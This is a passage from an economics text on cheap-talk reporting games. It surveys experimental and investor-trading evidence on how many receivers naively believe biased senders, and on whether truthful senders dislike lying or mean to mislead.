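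The argument also assumes that people play the inflated equilibrium, but the game has other equilibria. Without naive receivers, the most informative equilibrium of the example divides the scale into four groups of states, with boundaries at 0.25, 4.5 and 12.75. Ottaviani and Squintani prove that equilibria with divisions like this still exist when some receivers are naive, as long as there aren't too many. The sender names the middle of the group that contains the state, and both kinds of receiver choose that number. In the top group, for example, she says "18.9" and they choose it.

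Nobody inflates in this equilibrium, naive and strategic receivers both lose 8.3 on average, and education changes nothing. Switching to it from the last row of the table would cut the believers' loss from 73 to 8.3 but raise the strategic receivers' loss from 1.3 to 8.3.

Ottaviani and Squintani think this equilibrium depends on implausible beliefs. A sender in the top group could say "25" instead of "18.9", and naive receivers would follow her. To discourage this, strategic receivers must take the higher message as a sign of a lower state and choose a lower action, about 18.2 when α is 0.1.

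This is a fair criticism, but the inflated equilibrium has a similar problem on a scale with a ceiling. With α = 0.5, the sender never says anything below "2". To rule out lower messages, Ottaviani and Squintani assume that strategic receivers who hear "1" would conclude that the state is 25. The inflated equilibrium avoids such beliefs only on an unlimited scale, where the sender uses every message, but education doesn't reduce information there. So the ceiling that makes education harmful also weakens the case for expecting this equilibrium. The possibility that education reduces information is worth taking seriously, but it isn't a good enough reason to leave people uninformed.

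### When almost nobody is naive

As α approaches zero, inflation goes to infinity on an unlimited scale, which can't happen on a scale with a ceiling. Chen (2011), in *Perturbed communication games with honest senders and naive receivers*, studied a model in which the receiver may be naive and the sender may be honest, always telling the truth. As naive receivers and honest senders become vanishingly rare, play approaches a most informative equilibrium of the standard game, but the sender uses only messages at the top of the scale. In the example, strategic receivers would still learn which of the four groups the state is in, from tiny differences between messages close to "25". This is an extreme version of the inflation at Merrill Lynch, where Blodget never gave an Internet stock either of the two lowest grades.

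This limits how much information education can destroy. As the last believers disappeared, the strategic receivers' average loss would rise to 8.3, compared with 52 under babbling.

Chen also found that strategic receivers may respond to a more aggressive claim with a more moderate action. Honest senders cause this effect, presumably because exaggerators cluster at the highest claims, so the slightly lower claims come from senders who mean them. It can therefore be reasonable for a receiver to choose a lower action after a bolder claim, as it is in Chen's model.

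*Selecting Cheap-Talk Equilibria* (Chen, Kartik and Sobel, 2008) explains why the less informative equilibria can be ruled out. In the limit, a sender in the lowest state must do at least as well as she would if the receiver knew her state. In the example, a sender known to be in state 0 would get an action of 0 when she wants 1, for a loss of 1. Under babbling, the action is 12.5, which is far worse for her. With three groups, the action is 2.2 and her loss is 1.4, so that equilibrium fails too. With four, the action is 0.125 and her loss is only 0.77. For evenly distributed states and squared losses, only the most informative equilibrium meets the condition.

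The result holds only for equilibria in which the strategic sender's message never falls as the state rises. Chen and colleagues warn that without this restriction, any equilibrium of the standard game can be the limit, including babbling, at least when there are finitely many states, messages and actions. In that case, knowing that there are a few believers is not enough to predict how much a sender will reveal. It also matters whether people treat higher claims as evidence of higher states, which they plausibly do when the messages are numbers or grades.

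## Measure how naive people are: experiments and investor data

When the sceptics are strategic, the size of the lie depends heavily on α, the share of receivers who are naive. The same experiment can support an α of about 10% or about 30%, depending on how the researchers count naive receivers, so anyone who uses an estimate needs to know which counting method produced it.

### How to find someone's level

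Researchers infer a person's level from his choices over many rounds with different states. They work out what a player at each level would have done in those rounds and pick the level that best matches his choices.

Suppose a sender plays ten rounds of the five-state game with *b* = 1, and each state comes up twice. She says "2" both times in state 1, "3" and then "4" in state 2, "4" both times in state 3, and "5" every time in states 4 and 5. An L1 sender would have sent the same message in nine of the ten rounds, an L2 sender in five, an L3 sender in four and an honest sender in two.

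Hardly anyone follows a level perfectly, so the method has to allow for mistakes. In the simplest version, a player follows her level with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks one of the other four messages at random. If this sender is L1, an error rate of 10% fits her best, and the probability of her exact messages is 0.9⁹ × 0.025, or about 0.01. If she is L2, the best-fitting error rate is 50%, and the probability is 0.5⁵ × 0.125⁵, or about one in a million. Her messages are about 10,000 times as likely if she is L1 as if she is L2.

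Wang and colleagues used a refinement of this method in which mistakes are less likely the more they reduce a player's payoff. In *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, Cai and Wang (2003) used a cruder rule, assigning a person to a level if at least about 60% of their choices were within 1 of that level's predicted choices.

Both methods have trouble telling levels apart when they predict the same choice. In the example, four of the sender's nine L1 matches came in states 4 and 5, where L2 and L3 senders also say "5". Only states 1 and 2 separate all four levels, and with *b* = 2 only state 1 does. In *Cheap Talk Games*, Hsieh and Wang (2016) had each sender play 20 rounds, of which an average of 1.6 combined state 1 with *b* = 2. They gave up on separating the levels above L2.

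With only 20 rounds per sender, luck can also affect the classification. Hsieh and Wang checked this by repeatedly drawing 20 rounds at random, with replacement, from each sender's record and classifying her again each time. Only 41% of senders came out at the same level in at least 95% of these samples, and 15% did so in fewer than 60%.

Playing more rounds helps with this but gives people time to learn, and level-k models are meant to describe how they play before learning. In these experiments, both players saw the true state and their payoffs after every round. Cai and Wang found no clear trend over 31 rounds, and receivers earned slightly less in the last six rounds than in the first five. But they cite an earlier experiment by Blume and colleagues in which receivers did become less gullible. That experiment lasted 60 rounds, people met the same opponents about ten times, and everyone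 saw a summary of how other pairs had played.

Receivers are also hard to study because the researcher doesn't control which messages they hear. If senders say "5" most of the time, most of the data on receivers are responses to "5". With *b* = 1, the L1, L2 and L3 receivers all choose 4 in response. Only a believer chooses 5, so these data can help to estimate α even when they do little to distinguish the levels above L0.

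### Messages that reveal more than they should

Cai and Wang ran their main sessions with 92 people at the University of California, Los Angeles, most of them undergraduates. The state was 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9, and the receiver could choose any whole number from 1 to 9. Both players knew the bias, which was 0.5, 1.2, 2 or 4. No two people met more than once, and the computer picked the sender in each pair at random every round.

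The states are two apart, so a bias of 4 is two steps on the scale, like *b* = 2 in the five-state game, and babbling is again the only equilibrium. Wang and colleagues tested the same case at Caltech, and Hsieh and Wang tested it in Taiwan. The table shows the correlations they found, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

| Correlation with a bias of two steps | Equilibrium | Los Angeles | Caltech | Taiwan |
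|---|---|---|---|---|
| State and message | 0 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| Message and action | 0 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| State and action | 0 | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.24 |

Economists call this overcommunication because the messages contain more information than they would in any equilibrium. The three laboratories got very similar results, so the basic finding seems reliable.

With a bias of one step, messages in Los Angeles were again more informative than in the most informative equilibrium. But the correlation between state and action, which measures how much of the information receivers could use, was 0.62 there, 0.49 at Caltech and 0.53 in Taiwan, all below the 0.71 possible in equilibrium. (Wang and colleagues gave the equilibrium figure as 0.65, which Hsieh and Wang corrected.) Some of the information was lost when honest senders met suspicious receivers or liars met receivers who believed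 them.

The extra information didn't help receivers when the bias was large, either. With a bias of 4, receivers in Los Angeles averaged 65.8 points out of a possible 110. In theory, they would have averaged 71.6 by ignoring every message and choosing 5.

To test whether receivers simply deferred to someone better informed, Cai and Wang ran a session in which the sender's own information was sometimes wrong, and the results barely changed.

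These correlations don't measure naivety. A receiver who always subtracts the bias responds to messages as strongly as one who believes them. Informative messages could also come from senders who dislike lying, or from ordinary mistakes. Cai and Wang fitted the quantal response equilibrium model, in which players predict each other correctly but sometimes choose badly, more often when the mistake lowers their payoff only slightly. The model matched the correlation between state and action almost exactly, but it predicted an average sender payoff of 24 points, and senders earned 37. To estimate α, researchers have to look at what individual receivers did.

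### How many receivers believed

Cai and Wang classified the 32 people who played all 31 rounds with a bias of 4. Each was the receiver in about half of the rounds. Three were classified as L0 receivers, who believe the message, and three as L1 receivers, who discount it. Eleven chose 5 whatever message they heard. Cai and Wang call another nine sophisticated because their actions were close to the best response to the messages senders actually sent. The remaining six fitted no type.

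By this count α is 3/32, or 9%. With so few people, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 25%. The other types also overlap. After hearing "9", an L1 receiver should choose 7, a sophisticated one 6, and one who ignores messages 5. Since the rule accepts any action within 1 of the predicted one, an action of 6 counts towards all three.

The estimate also depends on how one treats the six people who fitted no type. Cai and Wang reproduced the overall results well by treating them as believers half the time and as random the other half. Counting three of the six as believers raises α to 19%. They also tried dropping the L2 type and dividing the people who then fitted no type equally between L0 and L1, and got about 30%.

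Average actions give a rough check that doesn't require classifying anyone. Senders said "9" in 332 of 580 rounds, and the true state in those rounds averaged 5.96. Receivers who heard "9" chose 6.61 on average. If a share α of them chose 9 and the rest correctly chose 5.96, then

9α + 5.96(1 − α) = 6.61, so α = 0.21.

The same calculation gives 0.24 for "7" and 0.59 for "5", a much rarer message. For "3" it gives a negative number, because receivers chose actions above both the message and the average state. The figures for "7" and "9" deserve the most weight, since those two make up 72% of all messages.

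Cai and Wang also worked out what each strategy would have earned against the opponents in this experiment.

| Strategy | As sender | As receiver |
|---|---|---|
| L0: tell the truth, or believe | 22.8 | 58.2 |
| L1: add the bias, or discount for it | 46.1 | 71.9 |
| L2: always say "9", or always choose 5 | 48.7 | 71.6 |
| Sophisticated | 50.3 | 76.6 |

Lying by the amount of the bias earned senders twice as much as honesty, although most receivers were not believers. Many of the other receivers still chose a higher action after a higher message, and that was enough to make the lie profitable. Believers earned 13 points a round less than they would have by ignoring every message. Even so, Cai and Wang saw no sign that the honest senders and the believers changed their behavior as the session went on.

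### What senders think receivers will do

The other two experiments classified only senders. A sender's level shows what she expects of receivers, which may have little to do with how she behaves when she is a receiver herself. Of the three L0 receivers in Los Angeles, two told the truth as senders, but the third nearly always said "9". Estimates of senders' levels help predict lies but can't replace an estimate of α.

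| Experiment | L0 | L1 | L2 or higher | Unclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 2 | 8 | 14 | 8 |
| Caltech | 1 | 4 | 11 | 1 |
| Taiwan, five states | 8 | 23 | 28 | – |
| Taiwan, three states | 7 | 15 | 37 | – |

The Caltech row covers only the main design, in which players changed partners after every round. Wang and colleagues report shares of 18% L0, 25% L1, 25% L2, 18% equilibrium and 14% sophisticated. Those percentages fit the 28 senders they classified across the main design and a second one, in which 12 pairs stayed together throughout. A third of the senders in the second design were honest, compared with one in 17 in the main design. Wang and colleagues attribute this to repetition, because a sender who will meet the same receiver again has a reason to protect her reputation.

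Wang and colleagues also recorded where the sender looked, because choices alone can't show how she arrived at her message. The screen showed a table of both players' payoffs for every state and action. In the main design, the sender had to work out the bias from this table.

Senders looked at the row for the true state about five times as long as at any other row, and at their own payoffs nearly 50% longer than at the receiver's. A receiver doesn't know the state, so a sender who wants to predict the receiver's reaction should consider the other rows too. Wang and colleagues conclude that senders didn't fully consider the receiver's point of view.

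The level-k model also predicts which actions a sender should look at. An L1 sender needs her payoffs from the actions *s* and *s* + *b*, and an L2 sender also needs her payoff from the next action up. Wang and colleagues classified six eye-tracked senders as L1 or L2 from their messages. Five of the six had gaze patterns that best fitted their own level, and the sixth came very close. This is better evidence for step-by-step reasoning than the messages alone, because several kinds of thinking can produce the same message.

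Senders' pupils also widened when they lied, by about 2% just after the decision for each step between the message and the truth. Pupils widen with mental effort as well as with emotion, so this could reflect either the work of choosing a lie or guilt about telling it. When the bias was 2, senders who looked more at the receiver's payoffs told bigger lies, averaging 0.88 steps compared with 0.71 for those who looked less, which doesn't fit well with guilt alone.

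Wang and colleagues then asked how well a receiver could do if he knew where the sender had looked. They fitted a statistical model to two thirds of the rounds and used it to predict the state in the remaining third from the message and the payoff rows the sender had looked at longest.

| | *b* = 1 | *b* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Receivers chose the wrong state | 58.5% | 77.9% |
| Model predicted the wrong state | 28.9% | 37.9% |
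| Receivers' average payoff | 87.5 | 80.9 |
| Payoff from following the model | 101.7 | 98.0 |

Following the model would have raised receivers' payoffs by 16% and 21%, closing about 60% of the gap to the maximum of 110. But these results come from only ten senders, after technical problems ruled out two others. The senders also had to study the payoff table to find the bias, and had not been told that their gaze might reveal what they knew. In the other design, which displayed the bias, following the model would have closed only 44% and 24% of the gap. The gains show that where senders looked revealed information about the state, but a sender who knew this could presumably look elsewhere.

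### The same people in a simpler game

Hsieh and Wang had 59 senders and 59 receivers in Taiwan play 20 rounds of the five-state game and then 40 rounds with three states. With three states and a bias of 1, babbling is already the only equilibrium, and an L2 sender always says "3".

Play moved closer to equilibrium in the simpler game. The correlation between state and action was 0.12, half its value with five states and a bias of 2. The share of senders at L2 rose from 47% to 63%. Of the 59 senders, 35 stayed at the same level, 18 moved up and 6 moved down.

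Hsieh and Wang suggest that the senders' beliefs about others had changed. In a complicated game, a sender might expect receivers to think less far ahead. Practice is another possible explanation, because everyone played the three-state game second, but it is a weaker one, since behavior changed little within either part of the session. Either way, an analyst can't measure a person's level once and assume it applies everywhere.

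The receivers' choices in this game give another estimate of α. When they heard "3" and the bias was 1, they took it literally 18% of the time (199 of 1,105 rounds). They chose 2 67% of the time, which was the best response to the senders they faced. The 18% is a share of choices, not of people, so some of it may come from receivers who believed the message only occasionally.

### Level-k against refinements of equilibrium

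The standard theory could be sharpened with refinements, extra conditions that rule out implausible equilibria. Economists have proposed many, and Kawagoe and Takizawa (2005) tested them with Japanese undergraduates in *Why Lying Pays*. In their game, the sender is type A or type B with equal probability and claims to be one or the other. The receiver then chooses X, Y or Z. The sender's payoff comes first in each cell.

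| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 4, 4 | 1, 1 | 2, 3 |
| Type B | 3, 1 | 2, 4 | 4, 3 |

The receiver prefers X if the sender is type A, Y if she is type B, and the safe choice Z if he can't tell. Type A wants him to recognize her, but type B wants to be mistaken for type A. In every equilibrium the receiver chooses Z. Refinements can only select among equilibria, so none can explain a receiver who hears "I am type A" and chooses X.

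In the two sessions devoted to this game, 69% of type B senders lied. Receivers who heard "I am type A" chose X 34% of the time and Z 55% of the time. The claim was true in only 54% of cases, so X would have earned an average of 2.6, while Z guaranteed 3. About a third of the time, receivers believed a message they would have done better to ignore. Play did not move toward equilibrium over 13 rounds.

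Level-k reasoning explains the pattern. An L0 receiver believes the message and chooses X after "I am type A" and Y after "I am type B". Against this receiver, a type B sender gets 3 by lying and 2 by telling the truth, so the L1 sender always claims to be type A. The L1 receiver expects this and chooses Z. The two common responses to "I am type A" are therefore X, chosen by L0 receivers, and Z, chosen by L1 receivers.

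Against the actual receivers, a type B sender also earned more by lying, averaging 3.4 compared with 2.8 for telling the truth. Sceptics, who chose Z and gave her 4, contributed more to the gain from lying than believers did. Telling the truth earned her less mainly because receivers usually believed her and chose Y.

In another game, both types of sender did best if the receiver chose Z. Almost all the refinements predict babbling, but senders told the truth in 66 of 78 cases. A level-k model predicts this truth-telling, because a sender facing a receiver who believed the message got 3 for telling the truth and 2 for lying. Kawagoe and Takizawa (2009) compared the theories systematically and concluded that level-k analysis explains the data better than the refinements do.

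The samples were small, with 26 students in the two sessions on the first game. Individual records survive for 13 of them, and the behavior they show is mixed. Only one person played the babbling equilibrium in both roles, and only one both told the truth as a sender and believed others' claims as a receiver. Four hid their type as senders but tended to believe other people's claims.

### Small investors and biased analysts

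Outside the laboratory, researchers usually can't observe the true state or choose the bias. Stock recommendations are a useful exception, because analysts' incentives to be too favorable are well known. In *Are small investors naive about incentives?*, Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2007) used New York Stock Exchange trading records to compare how large traders (mostly institutions) and small traders (mostly individuals) respond to recommendations.

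Malmendier and Shanthikumar found that large traders treated the recommendations as one grade lower than stated. They bought after a "strong buy", showed no unusual reaction to a "buy", and sold after a "hold". Small traders took the recommendations literally, buying after a "buy" and doing nothing unusual after a "hold". In the reporting game, the large traders would be receivers who subtract a grade, and the small traders would be receivers who believe the message.

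Analysts whose firms have ties to the underwriter, the bank that sells a company's new shares, have a stronger motive to recommend the company. Large traders discounted these analysts' positive recommendations more than other analysts' recommendations, while small traders treated them the same. The portfolios that resulted from small traders' response to recommendations had negative abnormal returns.

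Naivety isn't the only possible explanation:

- Small investors may not know which analysts have a conflict of interest, or may find it too much trouble to check. They would then lack information rather than fail to reason about it.
- A "buy" may simply draw attention to a stock. But a "hold" draws attention too, and small traders didn't buy after one.
- Someone who doesn't own a stock can't easily sell it, so a sceptical individual might do nothing after a "hold". This wouldn't explain why small traders bought after a "buy".
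- The size of a trade is an imperfect guide to who made it, since an institution can split a large order into small ones.

The analysts may also have believed their recommendations. An investor who trusts a sincere but over-optimistic analyst misjudges her accuracy rather than her motives. Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2009), in *Do Security Analysts Speak in Two Tongues?*, try to separate deliberate distortion from sincere over-optimism by comparing each analyst's recommendations with the earnings forecasts issued at the same time.

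Investors' ignorance of analysts' conflicts of interest is probably the most serious alternative explanation to naivety, because it could explain both why they trade as if the analysts' messages were literally true and why they fail to distinguish between analysts. The difference hardly matters to a sender deciding whether to exaggerate, since she gains from either kind of receiver. It matters more to a regulator, because disclosing conflicts of interest would help investors who don't know about them but not those who know and fail to take them into account.

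The trading data measure reactions weighted by how much investors trade and omit anyone who reads a recommendation and does nothing, so they don't give α as a share of people. The weighted figure would be more useful to an analyst who cares about total demand.

### Choosing a value for α

The laboratory evidence gives these readings:

| Evidence | Naive share |
|---|---|
| Los Angeles, receivers who met the L0 criterion | 9% |
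| Los Angeles, counting half of the unclassified | 19% |
| Los Angeles, average actions after "7" and "9" | 21–24% |
| Los Angeles, reclassified without L2 | about 30% |
| Taiwan, took "3" literally in the three-state game | 18% |
| Japan, took "I am type A" literally | 34% |

About 20% is a reasonable starting value for α, with a plausible range of 10% to 35%. Doing the calculation at both ends shows whether the answer depends on α within that range. In the earlier example with a lying cost of 0.01 and sceptics who ignore every message, a sender with a bias of 0.2 lies if α is above 25%. That threshold falls inside the range, so we can't predict from these estimates whether she will lie. With a bias of 0.4 the threshold is 6%, so she lies at any value in the table.

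If the sceptics are fully strategic, the best overstatement varies from about 3*b* at the highest estimate of the naive share to 10*b* at the lowest. Every estimate is below one half, so a sender who deals with receivers one at a time would do better if she could commit to honesty.

Not all receivers in these experiments were strategic, and not all of them ignored messages. Where the data exist, it is therefore better to record how receivers respond to each message than to use α. With squared losses, the sender's expected loss from a message depends only on the mean and variance of the actions that follow it. Cai and Wang's payoff table likewise uses the receivers' actual choices.

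Estimates of levels are harder to apply to another game than the range for α might suggest. The senders in Taiwan changed levels within a single session when the number of states fell from five to three, and the Caltech senders were more often honest when they kept the same partner. In *Robustness of Level-k Reasoning in Generalized Beauty Contest Games*, Shapiro, Shi and Zillante (2009) found that level-k models predicted behavior in guessing games well when everyone had the same information and a strong reason to coordinate, but that their success varied considerably when either condition changed. Reporting games don't meet the first condition, because one player always knows something that the other doesn't.

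The laboratory receivers were also mostly students, and the experimenters had told them exactly how the sender's interests differed from theirs. People who don't know the sender's motives are likely to be more credulous, while people who can see her record may be less so. For a different population, including language models, running a new test is safer. The researcher can show each receiver every possible message, state the sender's bias, give no feedback between rounds, and count how often the receiver acts as if the message were true.

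## Separate naive reasoning from dislike of lying

In every experiment on the reporting game, some senders told the truth when a lie would probably have earned them more. Such a sender may dislike lying, or she may be an L0 sender, who reports what she sees without thinking about how the receiver will react. She may also expect the receiver not to believe her, in which case she can mislead him by telling the truth.

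A receiver's trust is just as hard to interpret, because believing senders can be the best response when many of them dislike lying. A receiver who trusts for this reason will stop once honest senders become rare, but a naive receiver will go on believing, so a liar can keep exploiting him.

The sender's three possible motives lead to different behavior when circumstances change. Suppose she can send either a true message or a false one, and the receiver either follows the message or does the opposite. The table shows what would make a truthful sender start to lie.

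| Why she tells the truth | Her gain from a successful lie rises | The receiver's loss from it falls | She learns that he will follow her message |
|---|---|---|---|
| She dislikes lying | Lies if the gain is now large enough | Lies if harm was what held her back | Lies if the gain, now certain, is large enough |
| She doesn't think about the receiver | No change | No change | No change |
| She expects him to do the opposite | No change | No change | Lies |

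### Change the stakes

Uri Gneezy published an experiment in 2005 that varied both how much the sender gained from a successful lie and how much it harmed the receiver. The sender knew what two options, A and B, would pay each player, while the receiver knew nothing about the payoffs. She told him either that A would earn him more or that B would, and he then chose an option. A always paid him more, and B always paid her more. He never learned what the other option would have paid.

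In *Deception through telling the truth*, Sutter (2007) repeated three versions of this game with 570 people in Jena, Germany, and also asked each sender which option she expected the receiver to choose.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender's gain if the receiver chooses B | €1 | €1 | €10 |
| Receiver's loss if he chooses B | €1 | €10 | €10 |
| Senders who lied | 44% | 35% | 59% |
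| Told the truth and expected him to follow | 31% | 36% | 9% |
| Told the truth and expected him not to | 25% | 28% | 32% |

Gneezy had found that people lie more when they gain more and less when the receiver loses more. Sutter's results clearly support the first finding, but the drop in lying from 44% to 35% when the receiver loses more could be chance. Blazquiz-Pulido, Polonio and Bilancini (2024), in *Who's the deceiver*, ran the same three versions online with 593 senders, and 50.5%, 35% and 60.2% lied, respectively. In this larger sample, the effect of the receiver's loss is also clear.

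Generosity alone doesn't explain the honesty. Gneezy also found that people were less willing to take the same money if they had to lie for it, as Lafky, Lai and Lim (2022) recount in *Preferences vs. Strategic Thinking*.

A fixed cost of lying, like the one in the threshold *c*/*b*², can't explain why the receiver's loss matters to the sender. Battigalli, Charness and Dufwenberg (2013), in *Deception*, argue that guilt can explain it. In the reporting game, a believer expects to lose nothing, so a lie of size *x* leaves him *x*² worse off than he expected. Suppose the sender counts each unit of his disappointment as *w* units of her own loss. Her net gain from lying is then *x*(2*b* − *x*) − *wx*², which is largest at *x* = *b*/(1 + *w*). With *w* = 1, she overstates by half the bias. A sender with a fixed cost overstates by the whole bias or not at all, so the size of lies can help distinguish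 guilt from a fixed cost.

### Truths meant to mislead

The problem with this game, as Gneezy, Rockenbach and Serra Garcia point out, is that a sender's choice depends on whether she thinks the receiver will follow her message. The last two rows of Sutter's table show how much this matters. Between versions 2 and 3, the sender's gain rose from €1 to €10 while the receiver's loss stayed the same. The share of senders who told the truth and expected the receiver to follow fell from 36% to 9%, while the share who told the truth and expected him not to follow hardly changed. We would expect this if the first group disliked lying and the second was trying to mislead.

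Most of the second group misjudged the receivers, 72% of whom followed the message. If receivers in version 3 followed true and false messages equally often, a truthful sender earned 0.74 × 5 + 0.26 × 15 = €7.60 on average, and a liar earned €12.40.

A sender who expects not to be believed might tell the truth for moral reasons. To check this, Sutter had teams play the game and filmed their discussions. The vast majority of teams that sent the true message meant to deceive the receivers.

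Blazquiz-Pulido and colleagues used a different check, in which each sender also played a game where her message decided the option directly, so the receiver's trust no longer mattered. Of the 301 senders who told the truth in the original game, 68 said they expected the receiver to choose the other option. When the message alone decided, 41 of these 68 lied and 27 told the truth again. Those 27 were apparently honest people who expected receivers not to trust them.

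The other 233 truthful senders said they expected the receiver to follow, but 56 of them lied in the second game. Blazquiz-Pulido and colleagues conclude that these 56 had meant to deceive all along and hid this in the questionnaire. They therefore classify 62.5% of all senders as deceivers, compared with 49.1% by Sutter's method.

This conclusion about the 56 is doubtful. Suppose a sender in version 3 thinks 70% of receivers follow the message. Lying gains her 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4 points on average, but it gains her 10 when her message decides the outcome. If she dislikes lying as much as losing 6 points, she'll be honest in version 3 and lie when her message decides the outcome, even though she never meant to deceive anyone with the truth. Blazquiz-Pulido and colleagues found no sign that uncertainty about receivers affected the messages, but they measured uncertainty with the same questionnaire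 that they think these senders answered dishonestly. Without the 56, the share of deceivers is 53%.

In this online experiment 87% of receivers followed the message, far above the 10–35% range for α in the reporting game. But nobody had told these receivers that the sender's interests differed from theirs, so their trust doesn't show that they would ignore a conflict of interest they knew about.

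### Ask senders what they expect

Lafky and colleagues tried to observe senders' reasoning directly. The state was Blue or Green with equal probability, and the sender could say "Blue", "Green" or "either Blue or Green". The receiver then chose X, Y or Z.

| Receiver's choice | Payoffs if the state is Blue | Payoffs if the state is Green |
|---|---|---|
| X | 80 for each player | 30 for the sender, 10 for the receiver |
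| Y | 10 for each player | 10 for the sender, 80 for the receiver |
| Z | 50 for each player | 50 for each player |

In the only equilibrium outcome, the receiver always chooses Z and gets 50. Receivers actually averaged 57.6, so senders were overcommunicating.

In the main sessions, 160 students in Hong Kong played in teams of two. Before choosing a message, each teammate wrote down how they expected receivers to respond to each possible message, which message to send, and why. They then read each other's answers and chose separately, and the computer sent one of the two choices at random. This gave each teammate a reason to explain their real thinking.

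Senders chose the message that would earn them the most, given what they expected of receivers, 85% of the time. Research assistants who read the explanations found concern about payoffs in 95% of them and a wish to be truthful for its own sake in 6%. Senders also knew whether a round counted towards the receivers' pay, but this made little difference to how often they told the truth. Their messages were true 81% of the time when the round counted and 79% when it didn't.

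Lafky and colleagues conclude that strategic thinking is the main cause of overcommunication. But in their game, telling the truth seldom meant earning less. When the state was Green, a sender who expected receivers to take her literally would expect to get 50 from "either", 30 from "Blue" and 10 from "Green". "Either" was both true and the most profitable message, and senders chose it 53% of the time. Someone who disliked lying and someone who cared only about money would both have chosen it.

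Messages that went against the sender's own expectations are more revealing. When the state was Green, 6% of all messages were true and 24% were lies even though the sender expected a different message to earn more. Senders evidently made mistakes, but few knowingly gave up expected earnings to tell the truth.

Some dislike of lying carried over to the color game from another task, in which each person saw two dice and earned more for reporting a higher number. In the color game, 89% of messages from senders who reported the dice truthfully were true, compared with 75% of messages from those who lied about the dice.

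The senders also played a game in which they announced a choice of heads or tails, then won if the receiver chose the same side. In 25% of cases, the sender told the truth because she expected the receiver to assume she was lying. People therefore also deceive with the truth when they write down their expectations beforehand.

The color game shows why believing a message doesn't prove that a receiver is naive. After the precise message "Blue", 62% of receivers chose X, as if the message were true. It was true 75% of the time, so X was the better choice, earning an average of 0.75 × 80 + 0.25 × 10 = 62.5, compared with a guaranteed 50 from Z. After the vague message "either", 49% chose Z, which is the best choice if the message is taken literally. But 92% of these messages came from senders who had seen Green, so receivers who took the message literally earned 50 when Y would have earned them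 about 74 on average.

### Make senders plan ahead

If senders tell the truth because they haven't thought about the receiver's response, making them plan for every state might make them less honest. *Direct Response and the Strategy Method in an Experimental Cheap Talk Game* (Minozzi and Woon, 2018) tested this with 92 people. The state was a whole number from −100 to 100, and the only messages were "High" and "Low". In some sessions, the sender saw the state and then chose a message. In others, she set a cutoff before seeing the state, and the computer sent "High" if the state was above it, while the receiver chose an action for each message.

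Planning ahead made senders more naive. With a bias of 30, receivers chose roughly −50 after "Low" and 50 after "High", so a sender's best cutoff was near −30. Senders who saw the state first behaved much as if they used this cutoff, but those who planned ahead set cutoffs closer to 0. With a bias of 60, receivers' actions were on average 49 away from the state when senders saw it first and 37 away when senders planned ahead. Always choosing 0 would have put receivers 50 away on average.

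A stable dislike of lying doesn't explain this, because the payoffs were the same in both kinds of session. Minozzi and Woon also see the result as indirect evidence against level-k reasoning, since people who think about more possibilities should move up a level. They suggest that planning for every state was so demanding that senders used a simple rule instead. This would fit Hsieh and Wang's finding that senders reached higher levels in a simpler game. The receivers might also have caused part of the effect, since they had to plan ahead in the same sessions.

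### Let senders choose their words

Most reporting experiments make senders pick a number, which could itself encourage exaggeration. In *Numeric vs. Natural Language Messages in Experimental Cheap Talk Games*, Minozzi and Woon (2025) had some senders choose a number on a slider and others type whatever they liked. The 74 subjects played with a bias of 80 and then 40, on the same scale from −100 to 100.

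The correlation between state and action was 0.47 with numbers and 0.64 with text. About 72% of the typed messages still gave a precise figure, while others were vague ("a medium positive number") or useless ("Rainy days are not fun"). With the larger bias, senders earned an average of $1.16 more per round with text, but receivers' gain was too small to rule out chance.

Minozzi and Woon argue that a dislike of lying should be the same whatever the medium, so the difference between formats supports explanations based on limited strategic thinking. This argument is weak, because typing a false sentence may feel worse than moving a slider. *The aversion to lying* (2009) reports that freely worded messages led to the fewest lies in its experiment. The format clearly affects how much senders reveal, but the comparison doesn't show whether limited strategic thinking or a dislike of lying explains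 the effect.

Vague messages also make lies harder to count. When senders in a five-state game could also name a range of three states, 45% of messages were ranges, and 57% of those ranges contained the true state. That 57% need not reflect honesty, because a sender who said "3, 4 or 5" every time would be right 60% of the time.

### When 6 means 5

An exaggeration may mislead nobody if everyone understands it. In *Communication in context*, Casella, Kartik and colleagues studied promises about how to share $10. The sender promised the receiver an amount. If he agreed to play, she divided the money however she liked, and if he refused, they got $2 each. In another version, two senders made promises and the receiver chose between them.

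In Casella and colleagues' laboratory experiment, competition raised the average promise from $4.90 to $5.90. It did not significantly change what senders gave, what receivers expected or how often they agreed to play. Without competition, promises of $6 were rare, and more than half of the senders who made them gave nothing, compared with fewer than a fifth under competition. Receivers who heard "6" from competing senders most often expected $5, as did those who heard "5" from a single sender.

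If a sender promises $6 and gives $5 to a receiver who expected $5, she has lied by the literal meaning of her words, but by Sobel's definition she hasn't deceived him. A researcher who counted every broken promise as a deception would conclude that competition had made receivers worse off, although they got about as much as before.

This shared understanding had limits. Promises of $7 made up 21% of offers under competition, but the senders who made them gave little and receivers weren't persuaded. Some senders, however, promised $5 or $6 and gave nothing, which deceived anyone who expected a fair share. In an online version, 44% of receivers who heard "6" from competing senders expected the full $6. An analyst who assumed that online receivers discounted promises as much as laboratory receivers did would miss many who took them literally.

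The experiment also shows when it is reasonable to trust a promise. Casella and colleagues use a simple model in which a share θ of senders always keep their word and the rest give nothing. A promise of $5 is then worth $5θ on average, so a receiver who could take $2 instead should accept the promise if θ is at least 40%. If θ fell to 30%, the promise would be worth $1.50, and a receiver who knew this would take the $2, while a naive one would still accept the promise.

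### Does a person have a level?

Critics of level-k models object that people don't keep the same level from game to game, and 24 of Hsieh and Wang's 59 senders changed theirs. Some of Lafky and colleagues' senders even changed their stated beliefs between two rounds of the same game, without learning anything about the first round's outcome. But they had read a teammate's reasoning, which may have persuaded them.

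Crawford's account offers a reply because it treats levels as beliefs about other people rather than fixed abilities. A sender can reasonably expect one audience to believe her and another to be suspicious. But this defense makes the model less useful for predicting how someone will play a new game.

The other common criticism is that researchers choose levels after seeing the data. Crawford and Iriberri's prediction for O'Neill's card game is one answer. Lafky and colleagues' method is another, because their senders stated their beliefs before choosing a message. In the color game, the most common belief was that receivers would take every message literally, and only one of the three messages was best for a sender who believed this. A random choice would have matched it a third of the time, far below the 85% match rate that Lafky and colleagues found across all beliefs.

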